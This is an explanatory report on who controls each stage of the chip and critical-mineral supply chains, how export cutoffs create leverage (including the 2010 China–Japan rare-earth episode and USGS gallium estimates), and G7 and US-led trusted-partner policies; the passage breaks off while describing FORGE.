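# Securing semiconductor and critical-mineral supply chains: trusted partners, export controls and investment rules

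## How chips and critical minerals are produced, and who controls each stage

Advanced computer chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence, are made through a very long production chain, which depends on a second chain that turns ore into purified metals and magnets. At many stages of both, a few firms in a few countries do most of the production, so their governments can withhold what those firms make. Since 2022 the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part) and their partners have tried to keep rivals, mainly China, out of the sensitive stages by choosing suppliers, licensing exports, screening investment and paying for new plants. China has introduced its own controls. The general aim is called compartmentalisation, which means dividing a supply chain so that named countries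 or firms cannot own, supply, buy from or learn from its sensitive parts.

A critical mineral is one that a government lists as important to its economy or defence and at risk of interrupted supply. These lists vary by government and change over time. The United States, for example, added copper only in 2025. A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses, like a gallium wafer that could end up in a phone charger or a radar. The term also covers software and technical know-how. Governments control trade in dual-use goods mostly through export licences, which give permission, case by case or in general form, to send a controlled item abroad.

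### From a design to a working server

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, an American firm, is the biggest designer. AMD and Broadcom, also American, follow some way behind, and Huawei leads in China. None of the three American firms owns a factory that makes its AI processors. Their engineers describe the circuit in code, and specialised software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for faults before manufacture. Most of that software comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business based largely in the United States.

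Lithography then transfers the layout onto silicon. A machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon disc (a wafer) coated with a light-sensitive film. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet machines, the older type, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the newest machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors direct it to the wafer. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. It depends on German suppliers, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. ASML also leads in deep-ultraviolet machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

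Lithography is one step in a cycle that a factory repeats dozens of times. The factory lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, polishes the surface flat and starts on the next layer. An advanced wafer takes months to finish. The etching, deposition and inspection machines come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

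A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) put the share of Taiwan's TSMC at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. The research firm IDC (2026) defines the market more widely, including companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs, and expects TSMC's share of it to reach 44% in 2026. Both figures combine old and new processes, so neither measures TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which is probably higher than 75%. TSMC does have competitors in advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest "2-nanometre" generation (a trade name that no longer measures anything on the chip) to market in early 2026, before TSMC's customers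 did. But being first to market is little evidence of volume, and TSMC's share of revenue has continued to rise since.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked and wired memory chips, to get data to the processor quickly enough. Only three companies sell it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) reports that SK hynix of South Korea earned 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%. Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Either way, South Korean firms hold around four-fifths of the market. The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in the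 HBM ranking, though its share of the ordinary memory (DRAM) market rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

Packaging connects the processor to its memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them far more densely than a circuit board could. Packaging used to be a cheap, unglamorous part of the business, but it now limits how many AI chips the industry can ship. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. The packaged chips then go to assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build them into servers. The largest buyers are the American cloud companies, which install the servers in data centres with their own power supply, cooling and optical cabling.

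### From ore to metal and magnet

Production differs from mineral to mineral, but rare earths illustrate the general pattern well and go through the most stages. These seventeen metals are used in magnets, lasers and optics, and the "heavy" ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, are the scarcest. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, describes how they are produced in its study *Rare earth elements*.

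A mine crushes and mills hard rock, then concentrates the useful minerals by weight, by magnetism or by floating them off in froth. Acids turn the concentrate into a mixed compound that contains all the rare earths. In southern China and Myanmar, miners instead wash heavy rare earths out of clay with a chemical solution, which is cheap but can badly pollute groundwater. The next step, separating the elements, is the difficult one because they are chemically so alike. A plant stirs a watery solution of the mixture with an oily solvent that takes up one element very slightly more readily than its neighbour, lets the two liquids settle apart, and repeats the process.

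These plants are so large because purifying the elements takes many stages. If each contact between the liquids raises the ratio of one element to the other by half, even an ideal plant starting from equal parts needs 18 stages to bring one element of one pair to 99.9% purity. That purity requires a ratio of 999 to 1, and 1.5¹⁸ is the first power of 1.5 to exceed 999. A real plant must also recover the other element, waste little of either and deal with several pairs at once.

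Separating rare earths produces individual oxides. To make a magnet, a refiner converts the oxide to metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt, and casts the metal with iron and boron into flakes of alloy. The magnet maker mills the flakes to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field, fuses it with heat (sintering), then cuts, coats and magnetises the result. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnet strong when it gets hot.

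China's share grows at each stage from mine to magnet. In 2024, by the IEA's count, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of sintered magnets. In 2005, it made about half of the world's sintered magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share of refining at 85% in 2025, down from 91% a year earlier, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

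For the other main minerals, *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), uses the latest figures from the IEA's annual outlook. China refines 94% of the world's battery-grade graphite, 76% of its cobalt, 74% of its lithium, 47% of its copper and 31% of its nickel, but mines only between 2% and 8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel ore. The 31% figure for nickel understates China's position, because Chinese-owned firms control about 75% of refining capacity in Indonesia, the largest nickel refiner. Most published figures give shares by location, which can differ considerably from shares by owner.

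### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Ore is found in many countries, but a refinery can be built anywhere that ships can deliver concentrate, so refining tends to gather where it costs least. The IEA finds that a refining project outside the dominant country costs from 20% to over 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to run. Part of the gap comes from energy, feedstock and construction, and much of the rest comes from the dominant country's early start. In China, for example, magnet makers buy rare earths in bulk from nearby refiners, and most of the firms that build furnaces, presses and separation equipment are also Chinese. Only one supplier outside China makes equipment for one important magnet-making technique, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

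Copper smelting is an example of how concentration can lead to more concentration. A smelter traditionally earns a fee for turning a miner's concentrate into metal. China's share of world smelting capacity rose from around 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. There is now too little concentrate for the number of smelters, and the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero dollars a tonne. Chinese smelters still run at about 85% of capacity, while those elsewhere have fallen below 70%. If some smelters outside China close, China's share will rise further even without government restrictions from Beijing.

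Currently planned projects would not reverse this pattern either. The IEA expects planned rare-earth refineries outside China to handle around two-thirds of the output from mines outside China by 2035, and planned magnet factories to handle only a third. Without more refineries, some of the new ore would still have to go to China for processing.

### Why by-products respond slowly to price

Hardly anyone mines specifically for gallium or germanium, so their supply does not respond to higher prices the way copper's does. Producers recover gallium mainly while processing bauxite for aluminium or processing zinc, and germanium from zinc ores and coal.

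A hypothetical smelter that sells 100,000 tonnes of zinc a year at $3,000 a tonne and 10 tonnes of germanium at $2,000 a kilogram earns $300 million from zinc and $20 million from germanium. If the price of germanium doubles, the smelter gains another $20 million, about what it would gain from a 7% rise in the price of zinc. That is too little to justify opening a new zinc mine. The owner can capture more of the germanium already passing through the smelter, but this requires a recovery circuit that takes years to build, and the owner has to believe that the high price will last longer than that.

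The record since 2023 fits this account. China began to license gallium and germanium exports in August of that year. The Chinese price of low-purity gallium rose 75% between June 2023 and October 2024, from $240 to $420 a kilogram, according to the US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Gallium* (2025). A year later, USGS's *Gallium* (2026) still put China's share of primary production at 99%. Companies had announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but Japan and Russia remained the only other producers. In Tennessee, a group of zinc mines whose ore contains both gallium and germanium suspended work in November 2023, three months after licensing began, and USGS's *Zinc* (2026) lists them as still idle. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since any new plant takes years to build, whether or not its product is a by-product. The Tennessee case is stronger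 evidence because the mines already existed.

Rare earths have a related difficulty, which the industry calls the basket problem. They come out of the ground together, so a miner who wants neodymium also gets large amounts of cerium and lanthanum. Those two make up almost half of the rare-earth market by weight but very little of it by value. Mining more neodymium also produces more cerium, which somebody has to sell, store or write off.

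### Where the two chains meet

Some minerals used in chipmaking stay in the finished product, while others are used only during manufacturing. A shortage of the second kind stops production even though the chips contain none of them.

Gallium stays in the finished product, but usually not in the AI processor, which is made of silicon. According to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*, about 79% of US gallium consumption is in wafers of gallium arsenide, gallium nitride or gallium phosphide. Manufacturers turn these wafers into radio chips, lasers and power electronics. Data centres use these components in some of the optical links between servers and some of the converters that supply the servers with electricity, so a gallium shortage would affect the equipment around the processor first.

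Processors contain tiny amounts of germanium because chipmakers grow a silicon-germanium alloy inside some transistors to speed up the current. In the newest designs, they also grow temporary layers of the alloy and later etch them away. The glass in fibre-optic cables contains germanium too. Tungsten forms many of the microscopic contacts between the transistors and the wiring above them, which is mostly copper. China mines almost 83% of the world's tungsten, according to the USGS. Tin solder joins the chip to its package, and EUV machines use tin to produce their light.

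Chipmakers use helium only in the factory, where it cools wafers and flushes out equipment. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East affected chipmakers by disrupting helium production in Qatar, the world's largest exporter.

Chip factories also use rare-earth magnets, in the motors that position the wafer to within nanometres inside a lithography machine and in the pumps and robots around it. The chips contain none, but data centres use these magnets in hard drives and cooling fans. Chip factories also use two other rare earths, yttrium in compounds that line the chambers where plasma etches the wafer, and cerium in the oxide that polishes it. If new magnets stopped arriving, a chip factory could keep running for a while because the ones in its machines last for years, but the companies that build and repair those machines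 would be affected sooner.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia largest |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Most of the market between them |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole seller |
| Foundry fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 75%, 6%, 5% of revenue, Q3 2026 (Counterpoint Research) |
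| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month (IDC) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan) and others | Several competitors |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | China | 60%, 2024 (IEA) |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | China | 85%, 2025 (IEA) |
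| Sintered rare-earth magnets | China, Japan | 94% and about 5%, 2024 (IEA) |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% (USGS) |
| Tungsten, mining | China | Almost 83% (USGS) |
| Graphite (battery-grade), cobalt, lithium, refining | China | 94%, 76%, 74% (BOFIT) |
| Copper, refining | China | 47% (BOFIT) |
| Nickel, refining | Indonesia, China | Indonesia largest; China 31% (BOFIT) |

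## When dependence gives one state power over another

China refines most of the world's magnet rare earths, and one Dutch company sells every EUV machine. How much influence Beijing or The Hague could gain by stopping sales depends on what the buyers would lose and what they could do about it, which market shares don't measure.

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. People often confuse it with concentration, dependence and chokepoints. A market is concentrated when a few suppliers make most of the output. A buyer's dependence on a particular supplier is the loss the buyer would still suffer if that supplier stopped selling and the buyer did what it could to replace the goods. A chokepoint is a stage of production that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly.

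A market can be concentrated without making buyers dependent. If one country mined the world's whole supply of a pigment, potters could switch to another colour. But a landlocked country with a single gas pipeline depends on the neighbour at the other end, even though dozens of countries export gas. A government can use a chokepoint as leverage only if it has legal control over the firms there and can tolerate the sales they would lose.

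A high import share is therefore weak evidence of leverage. Suppose two countries each buy 90% of their supply of a metal from the same rival, and neither can substitute another metal. The first has a year's stock and a closed refinery that it can restart in nine months. The second has six weeks' stock and would need three years to build a refinery. A cutoff would cost the first country little more than restarting its refinery, while factories in the second would go without most of the metal for nearly three years.

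### From Hirschman to a formal model

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) after Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. Trade benefits both sides, so either can threaten to interrupt it, but the threat gives more power to the side that could more easily manage without the other. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) describes Hirschman's test of dependence as how well a country could replace its trading partner, as both supplier and customer, if trade between them stopped.

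Hirschman measured concentration rather than calculating that loss, with an index that economists still use, mostly to study competition between firms. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. Five equal suppliers score 0.2 (five times 0.2²) and a monopolist scores 1. The world's supply of sintered magnets, with 94% from China and about 5% from Japan, scores almost 0.89. The index is useful for finding where leverage might exist, but it does not account for substitutes or stocks.

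In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) shifted the focus from pairs of trading countries to networks. They point out that many networks grow lopsided, with most traffic passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic. It can also deny an adversary access, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, the state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using it. Their cases were the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

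The idea applies fairly well to chips and minerals. The important difference is that chokepoints in goods usually take longer to cause harm, which gives the target time to adapt. Losing SWIFT hurts a bank at once because it cannot stockpile payment messages. But a magnet maker can stockpile dysprosium, and a chip factory that already owns an EUV machine can keep running it for as long as it can get parts and repairs.

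The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, put a ceiling on what a threat can achieve. The target will do what the other state demands only if complying costs it no more than refusing:

C ≤ L

Here C is the cost of complying and L is the loss the target would suffer without the supply, after finding what substitutes it can. If losing a mineral would cost a country $5 billion, it might make a concession it values at $4 billion to avoid that loss, but not one it values at $6 billion. It would concede less if it doubted the threat. A government that sees an even chance of a bluff would, on a simple reckoning, give up at most $2.5 billion. The target must also believe that compliance will keep the supply flowing. A ban that stays in place whatever the target does may weaken the target, but gives it no reason to change its conduct.

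In the simplest version of their model, where the threatening state cuts off some of the inputs that a country uses, the loss is:

L = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on those inputs. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when producers can more easily replace one input with another. β, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much output grows when all inputs grow together. The formula gives the fall in output on a logarithmic scale.

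If inputs make up 5% of spending and β is 0.9, losing them lowers output by about 1% when substitution is easy (σ = 5) and by about 21% when it is hard (σ = 1.2). When σ is 1 or less, losing any input stops production altogether. That is too extreme for a real economy, where firms have stocks and can change what they make, but it explains why a very small purchase can matter so much.

A government can demand more by threatening several things at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes much of a powerful state's influence to such "joint threats", for example to withhold both chips and access to dollar finance. In the paper, the most useful inputs for this purpose, such as rare earths, are widely used, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes.

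Carrying out a threat usually hurts the sender too, because its own firms lose customers. Clayton and colleagues note that a government may accept this loss to protect its reputation with other targets. In their model, firms also respond before any cutoff happens. If they expect a threat, they move some production home, which reduces the loss a cutoff would cause and so weakens the threat.

### What a cutoff of gallium or germanium would cost

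The USGS has estimated L for two minerals. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) models a year in which China exports neither metal. It removes China's net exports from the market outside China, allows for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, and finds the price at which the remaining supply would match demand. For this calculation, the USGS estimated that a 1% rise in the price of gallium reduces demand by about 0.53% and increases supply by 0.40%. For germanium, the figures are 0.245% and 0.69%.

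The modellers then traced the shortage through the US economy with input-output tables, which record what each of 405 industries buys from the others. A program searched for the pattern of production closest to the one before the cutoff, within the limits set by the missing mineral and each industry's capacity. In the model, the shortage directly affected only the part of an industry that uses the mineral, because most of what the chip industry makes needs no gallium. Finally, they subtracted the higher cost of the mineral from its users' profits.

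| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| China's net exports, 2022 | 159 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| World production, 2022 | 638 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| Price outside China after the cutoff | More than 2.5 times as high | 26% higher |
| Quantity available outside China | 39.5% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Fall in US GDP, central estimate | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Fall in US GDP, low to high case | $1.7 to $8.2 billion | $0.01 to $1.1 billion |

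Gallium and germanium show how poorly market share predicts loss. *Innovation Lightbulb* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, put China's share of raw production at 98% for gallium and 67% for germanium. Gallium's share is about one and a half times germanium's, but its estimated loss is almost eight times as large. Stocks and capacity outside China explain much of the gap. Stocks alone could replace as much as 58% of China's germanium exports.

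The study's figures also suggest that the lost output is worth roughly 15 times what buyers normally spend on gallium in a year. Higher prices account for 6.1% of the $3.1 billion, or about $190 million. Buyers get 60.5% of their old quantity at about 2.6 times the old price, so the extra they pay is roughly equal to their original bill (1.6 × 0.605 ≈ 0.97), which puts that bill at about $200 million a year. Because the United States produces no primary gallium, this is a fair guide to what it spends on imports of the metal, its compounds and wafers. Only 39.5% of the gallium goes missing, so each dollar's worth of missing gallium costs the economy about $40.

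China would give up much less. At the mid-2023 Chinese price of $240 a kilogram, 159 tonnes of low-purity gallium would sell for $38 million. Purer metal and wafers cost more, so the total would be higher, but probably still far below the American loss. Because China would lose so little, its threat is easy to believe.

It may not achieve much, though. The loss of $3.1 billion is about 0.013% of US GDP, and a government that cared only about GDP would not change an important policy to avoid it. The supply matters more to a government worried about getting gallium for radars and germanium for infrared lenses, because a shortage of weapons can do harm that GDP does not measure.

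Combining the threats adds little in this case. USGS estimates that cutting off both metals would cause a $3.4 billion loss, slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, because the shortages would hit many of the same industries. Joint threats should be more effective when the inputs are used in unrelated parts of the economy.

All these estimates are uncertain. The model leaves out foreign-made devices that American firms might no longer be able to buy, and it treats all forms of each metal as interchangeable, although a firm that needs a perfect crystal cannot use raw metal. Both simplifications probably make the estimated loss too small. The model also assumes that customers cannot switch between fibre-optic cable and wireless, which makes the estimated loss too large. The low and high cases come from changing the assumptions and are not statistical confidence intervals.

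### Japan and the rare-earth restrictions of 2010

China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. Traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped, and on 24 September Japan released the captain.

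Whether China ordered a halt is still disputed. The Chinese government denied it, while *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) treats it as fact. The question is hard to settle from trade figures because the July quota, which came two months before the collision, applied to every buyer, so shipments to Japan would probably have fallen that autumn even without a halt.

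It is unclear whether the reported halt in rare-earth exports secured the captain's release. China had also suspended ministerial contacts and detained four Japanese citizens. Some firms held stocks of rare earths, and Japan freed the captain well before a shortage could have closed many factories. If the halt influenced the decision, it did so because Japan feared the effects of a longer one.

The effect on prices is much clearer. By 2011 they had risen by factors ranging from 10, for terbium and europium, to 45, for cerium. Some firms refused to sell their stocks because they feared they could not replace them. Prices began to fall later that year, and China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

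Japan became less dependent on China, though unevenly. China's share of its rare-earth imports fell from around 90% before the dispute to around 60% a decade later. Some of the new supply came from Lynas, an Australian miner that Japan had helped to finance. Lynas's Malaysian plant began producing light rare-earth oxides in 2013. Japan still relied almost entirely on China for dysprosium and terbium.

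Using less of a material also reduces dependence, but import shares don't capture this. Toyota, Honda and Hitachi were among the companies that announced efforts to use less rare earth material as early as 2010. Alfaro and colleagues tested whether this happened more widely. They scored each manufacturing industry by how much of each rare earth it needs, directly and through its suppliers, and by how hard that element is to replace. They then used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or avoiding them, and compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

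Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained 7.4% more of these patents. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster than those of other industries in the same country. Neither effect appeared in China, where rare earths remained plentiful. Daesung Electric, a Korean company, cited the price of rare earths as its reason for patenting a position sensor that works without rare-earth magnets.

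The restrictions are a more likely cause of these results than rising demand for electric cars and wind turbines. The researchers controlled for demand, subsidies and each industry's total patenting, and the surge in rare-earth patents faded after the restrictions ended in 2015, although demand for electric cars did not. The export result is less secure because it is strongest for Japan and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the United States alone. The comparison is also only between industries, so exposed industries could have done better than others while the whole economy did worse.

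To estimate the overall effect, the researchers built a model of world trade and imposed a Chinese export tax large enough to match the gap between prices inside and outside China. With innovation included, real GDP outside China fell by 0.013% to 0.029%, depending on the region. When they held technology fixed, it fell by 0.041% to 0.076%. Innovation therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the damage. It also reduced China's gain from about 0.15% of GDP to 0.056%. The researchers set the strength of innovation in the model to match their patent results, so the model extends those results but does not independently confirm them.

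### Does leverage wear away with use?

Many people conclude from 2010 that a state can use this kind of leverage only once or twice before its customers stop depending on it. The first step in their argument, that a cutoff makes buyers expect another, is well supported. Before 2010, official reports and companies rarely discussed China's near-monopoly on rare earths. Afterwards, Alfaro and colleagues found, companies mentioned rare earths much more often in calls with investors, and many of these mentions concerned ways to use less.

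Buyers must also act on that expectation, and they did so far more in research than in mining and refining. Lynas opened its plant, but the Mountain Pass mine in California shut down in 2015 when its owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt, and reopened only in 2018 under another company. Cost probably explains the difference. A carmaker can redesign a motor within its ordinary research budget, while a refinery needs hundreds of millions of dollars and years of high prices to recover that investment.

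The argument also requires the changes to last after supply returns. A bankrupt refinery may never reopen. A design that needs no rare earths remains available, although a manufacturer may go back to the old one if magnets become cheap again.

Finally, the changes have to reduce dependence faster than other things increase it. Growing demand can outweigh savings: if carmakers halve the dysprosium in each motor but build three times as many motors, they need one and a half times as much dysprosium as before. The seller can also expand its share of the market. China's share of sintered magnets nearly doubled between 2005 and 2024, so on this measure the world had more reason to fear a cutoff in 2024 than in 2005, five years before the Japanese episode.

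Heavy rare earths are the clearest counterexample. Dysprosium is among the hardest of these elements to replace, and China still separates the large majority of the world's supply. Lynas did not produce its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia until 2025, about fifteen years after the trawler collision. In April of that year, China again restricted exports of rare earths and magnets.

In the argument's defence, the world might well depend on China even more today without the shock of 2010, and the patent results support this. But a government deciding whether to use its leverage cares how soon it will lose it, and fifteen years was not long enough to end China's leverage over heavy rare earths. The seller can also slow this loss by restricting supply for a few years and then selling freely again, because lower prices can ruin the competitors that opened in the meantime.

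## What makes a supplier trusted: the G7 and its partner groups

A government that wants to depend less on China has to decide which other suppliers to accept. The G7 and several US-led groups say they want "trusted partners". Countries that qualify may receive investment, long-term purchase contracts and access to advanced chips. Yet neither the G7's latest declaration on critical minerals nor the founding text of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, defines the term.

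### What "trusted" could mean

A country might earn trust by sharing the buyer's security aims, competing without dumping subsidised goods, meeting labour and environmental standards, or keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. Some countries do only some of these things. A close military ally may tolerate forced labour in its mines, for example, while a country whose mines meet high standards may decline to control what its traders do with American chips.

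Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* want "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices" and protection of sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not mention labour or the environment. The December 2025 version, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, also includes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology" and strengthen American prosperity. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks that sentence.

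At their summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7 (2026) said more about standards. They promised to align mining with international labour standards, pointed to a new toolkit for identifying forced labour, and asked development banks to help raise mining standards in poorer countries.

Buyers of chips must be trusted as well as suppliers. A senior US diplomat argued in June 2026 that advanced chips must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). A data-centre company that pays on time and treats its staff well can still fail this test if it passes its chips to a Chinese firm.

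Decoupling, de-risking and friend-shoring are all policies towards a rival, but only friend-shoring needs a list of trusted countries. Suppose a country buys 90% of its magnets and most of its toys from China. Decoupling would end both trades. De-risking would reduce only the dependence that China could exploit, perhaps by cutting its share of the magnets to 60% and leaving the toy trade alone. A stockpile or a neutral seller would also help, so de-risking doesn't require allies. Friend-shoring would send the replacement orders to allies. Resources for the Future's *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026) describes the Biden administration's version as moving key manufacturing out of China and into allied economies.

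### From Hiroshima to Evian

At Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders wrote that they were "not decoupling or turning inwards" and that resilience required "de-risking and diversifying". They created a platform to coordinate their responses to economic coercion but set no targets for any mineral.

At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, G7 leaders adopted a Critical Minerals Action Plan built around "standards-based markets". Buyers would reward minerals produced to agreed standards, so that a mine that pollutes or underpays its workers could not win every contract by charging less. Canada also launched a Critical Minerals Production Alliance to find and finance projects. The Government of Canada's *Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance* page, which uses the group's current name, lists 69 investments, partnerships and other measures since then, in three rounds.

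At Evian, the G7 leaders set a numerical target for rare earths and magnets. They also counted 195 minerals projects that G7 and partner countries had announced since the start of 2026, worth €64 billion in total, or about €330 million each on average. The total is a poor guide to future output because it includes purchase contracts and share stakes, and an announced refinery may never open.

The G7 has done much less on semiconductors. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers created a Semiconductors Point of Contact Group, where officials exchange information on research, market distortions and supply crises. The group does not issue licences or fund factories. At Evian, the leaders promised to coordinate "policy measures for technology control" but announced no measures for chips. The G7 is not an obvious place to coordinate chip supply, because neither Taiwan nor South Korea is a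 member.

### What the 60% target would require

The leaders aim to cut their dependence on any single supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets outside the G7 and its partner countries to under 60% by 2030, and to 50% "as soon as possible". In practice, that supplier is China. The declaration contains no starting figure and no definition of the percentage, which could refer to imports, consumption or something else.

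China produced 85% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2025 and 94% of its sintered magnets in 2024. These shares are the nearest available figures for how much the G7 and its partners depend on China. If their dependence is the same, the arithmetic for every 100 tonnes they use today is as follows.

| | Refined magnet rare earths | Sintered magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Supply from outside China now | 15 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
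| Needed for a 60% Chinese share, demand unchanged | 40 tonnes (2.7 times as much) | 40 tonnes (6.7 times) |
| Needed for a 60% Chinese share, demand 30% higher | 52 tonnes (3.5 times) | 52 tonnes (8.7 times) |
| Needed for a 50% Chinese share, demand 30% higher | 65 tonnes (4.3 times) | 65 tonnes (10.8 times) |

If demand rises 30%, refining outside China would have to grow by about 28% a year from 2025 to 2030 to meet the target, while China's sales would fall only slightly, from 85 tonnes to 78. The refining part of the target is ambitious but conceivable, because China's share of refining dropped six percentage points in 2025 alone and would have to drop another five a year. The magnet part looks unlikely to be met. Magnet output outside China would have to grow by about 43% a year from 2024, and companies have planned too few magnet factories to use even the rare earths mined outside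 China.

These figures probably make the task look harder than it is, because China uses many of its own magnets. Suppose Chinese factories use 60 of every 100 tonnes of magnets made worldwide, all made in China. Of the remaining 40 tonnes, 34 would come from China and 6 from elsewhere, a Chinese share of 85%. Output outside China would then need to grow 2.7-fold, from 6 tonnes to 16, instead of 6.7-fold. However, G7 countries also import many motors that contain Chinese magnets, and trade statistics for magnets don't count those.

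Meeting the target would weaken China's leverage but not end it. A buyer that relies on China for 59% of its supply could still lose that share in a cutoff. In the USGS model of a gallium ban, a smaller loss more than doubled the price.

The target changes little for the EU. Resources for the Future notes that the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act already has a 2030 benchmark of no more than 65% of annual processing from any single outside country.

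Ministers were to set targets for other minerals by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of them by early December. Cobalt shows why a 60% limit would be hard to extend. China refined about 175,000 of the world's 222,000 tonnes in 2024, or 79%. Resources for the Future estimates that the most promising refining projects in countries that might join FORGE, the US-launched minerals forum, could add 37,350 to 40,350 tonnes of output before 2030. If every project opened and all other output stayed the same, China would still refine about 67% of the world's cobalt.

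### Traceability and the Alliance

Buyers can favor trusted suppliers only if they can tell where their minerals come from. Smelters often mix ore from several mines, and no test of the metal can then reliably identify the sources. Suppliers therefore have to keep batches apart or record how much came from each source, and pass that record on with every sale. G7 leaders plan to test such a system on lithium and nickel, then add five minerals a year, with particular attention to rare earths. At that pace, covering the 60 minerals on the 2025 US list would take about twelve years.

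The choice of nickel shows the limits of tracing minerals by origin alone. In an annex on the Alliance, the G7 (2026) plans a system "based on the origin criterion", meaning the place a mineral comes from. But Chinese-owned firms control most of Indonesia's nickel refining. Unless the system also recorded owners, a certificate of Indonesian origin would be accurate but would not show the dependence on Chinese-owned firms that concerns the buyer.

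Under the terms in the same annex, the country that holds the G7 presidency chairs the Alliance. The United States takes over both roles in 2027. Senior officials meet at least every three months, and members review progress once a year. A small support office can analyse and advise but works "without decision-making authority". Envoys from the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission represent the members, and a new country needs their approval to join. The leaders described the Alliance as non-binding, so a member that misses the 60% target faces no penalty.

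### FORGE, Pax Silica and what their members owe

The United States launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE) at a ministerial meeting in Washington on 4 February 2026. It replaced the Minerals Security Partnership, which had 14 countries and the EU as members. Resources for the Future counts 55 foreign delegations at the meeting but describes countries as "prospective" members, so attendance is a poor measure of commitment. In July, FORGE partners created one working group to find and finance projects and another to coordinate policy, including the disputed proposal for price floors.

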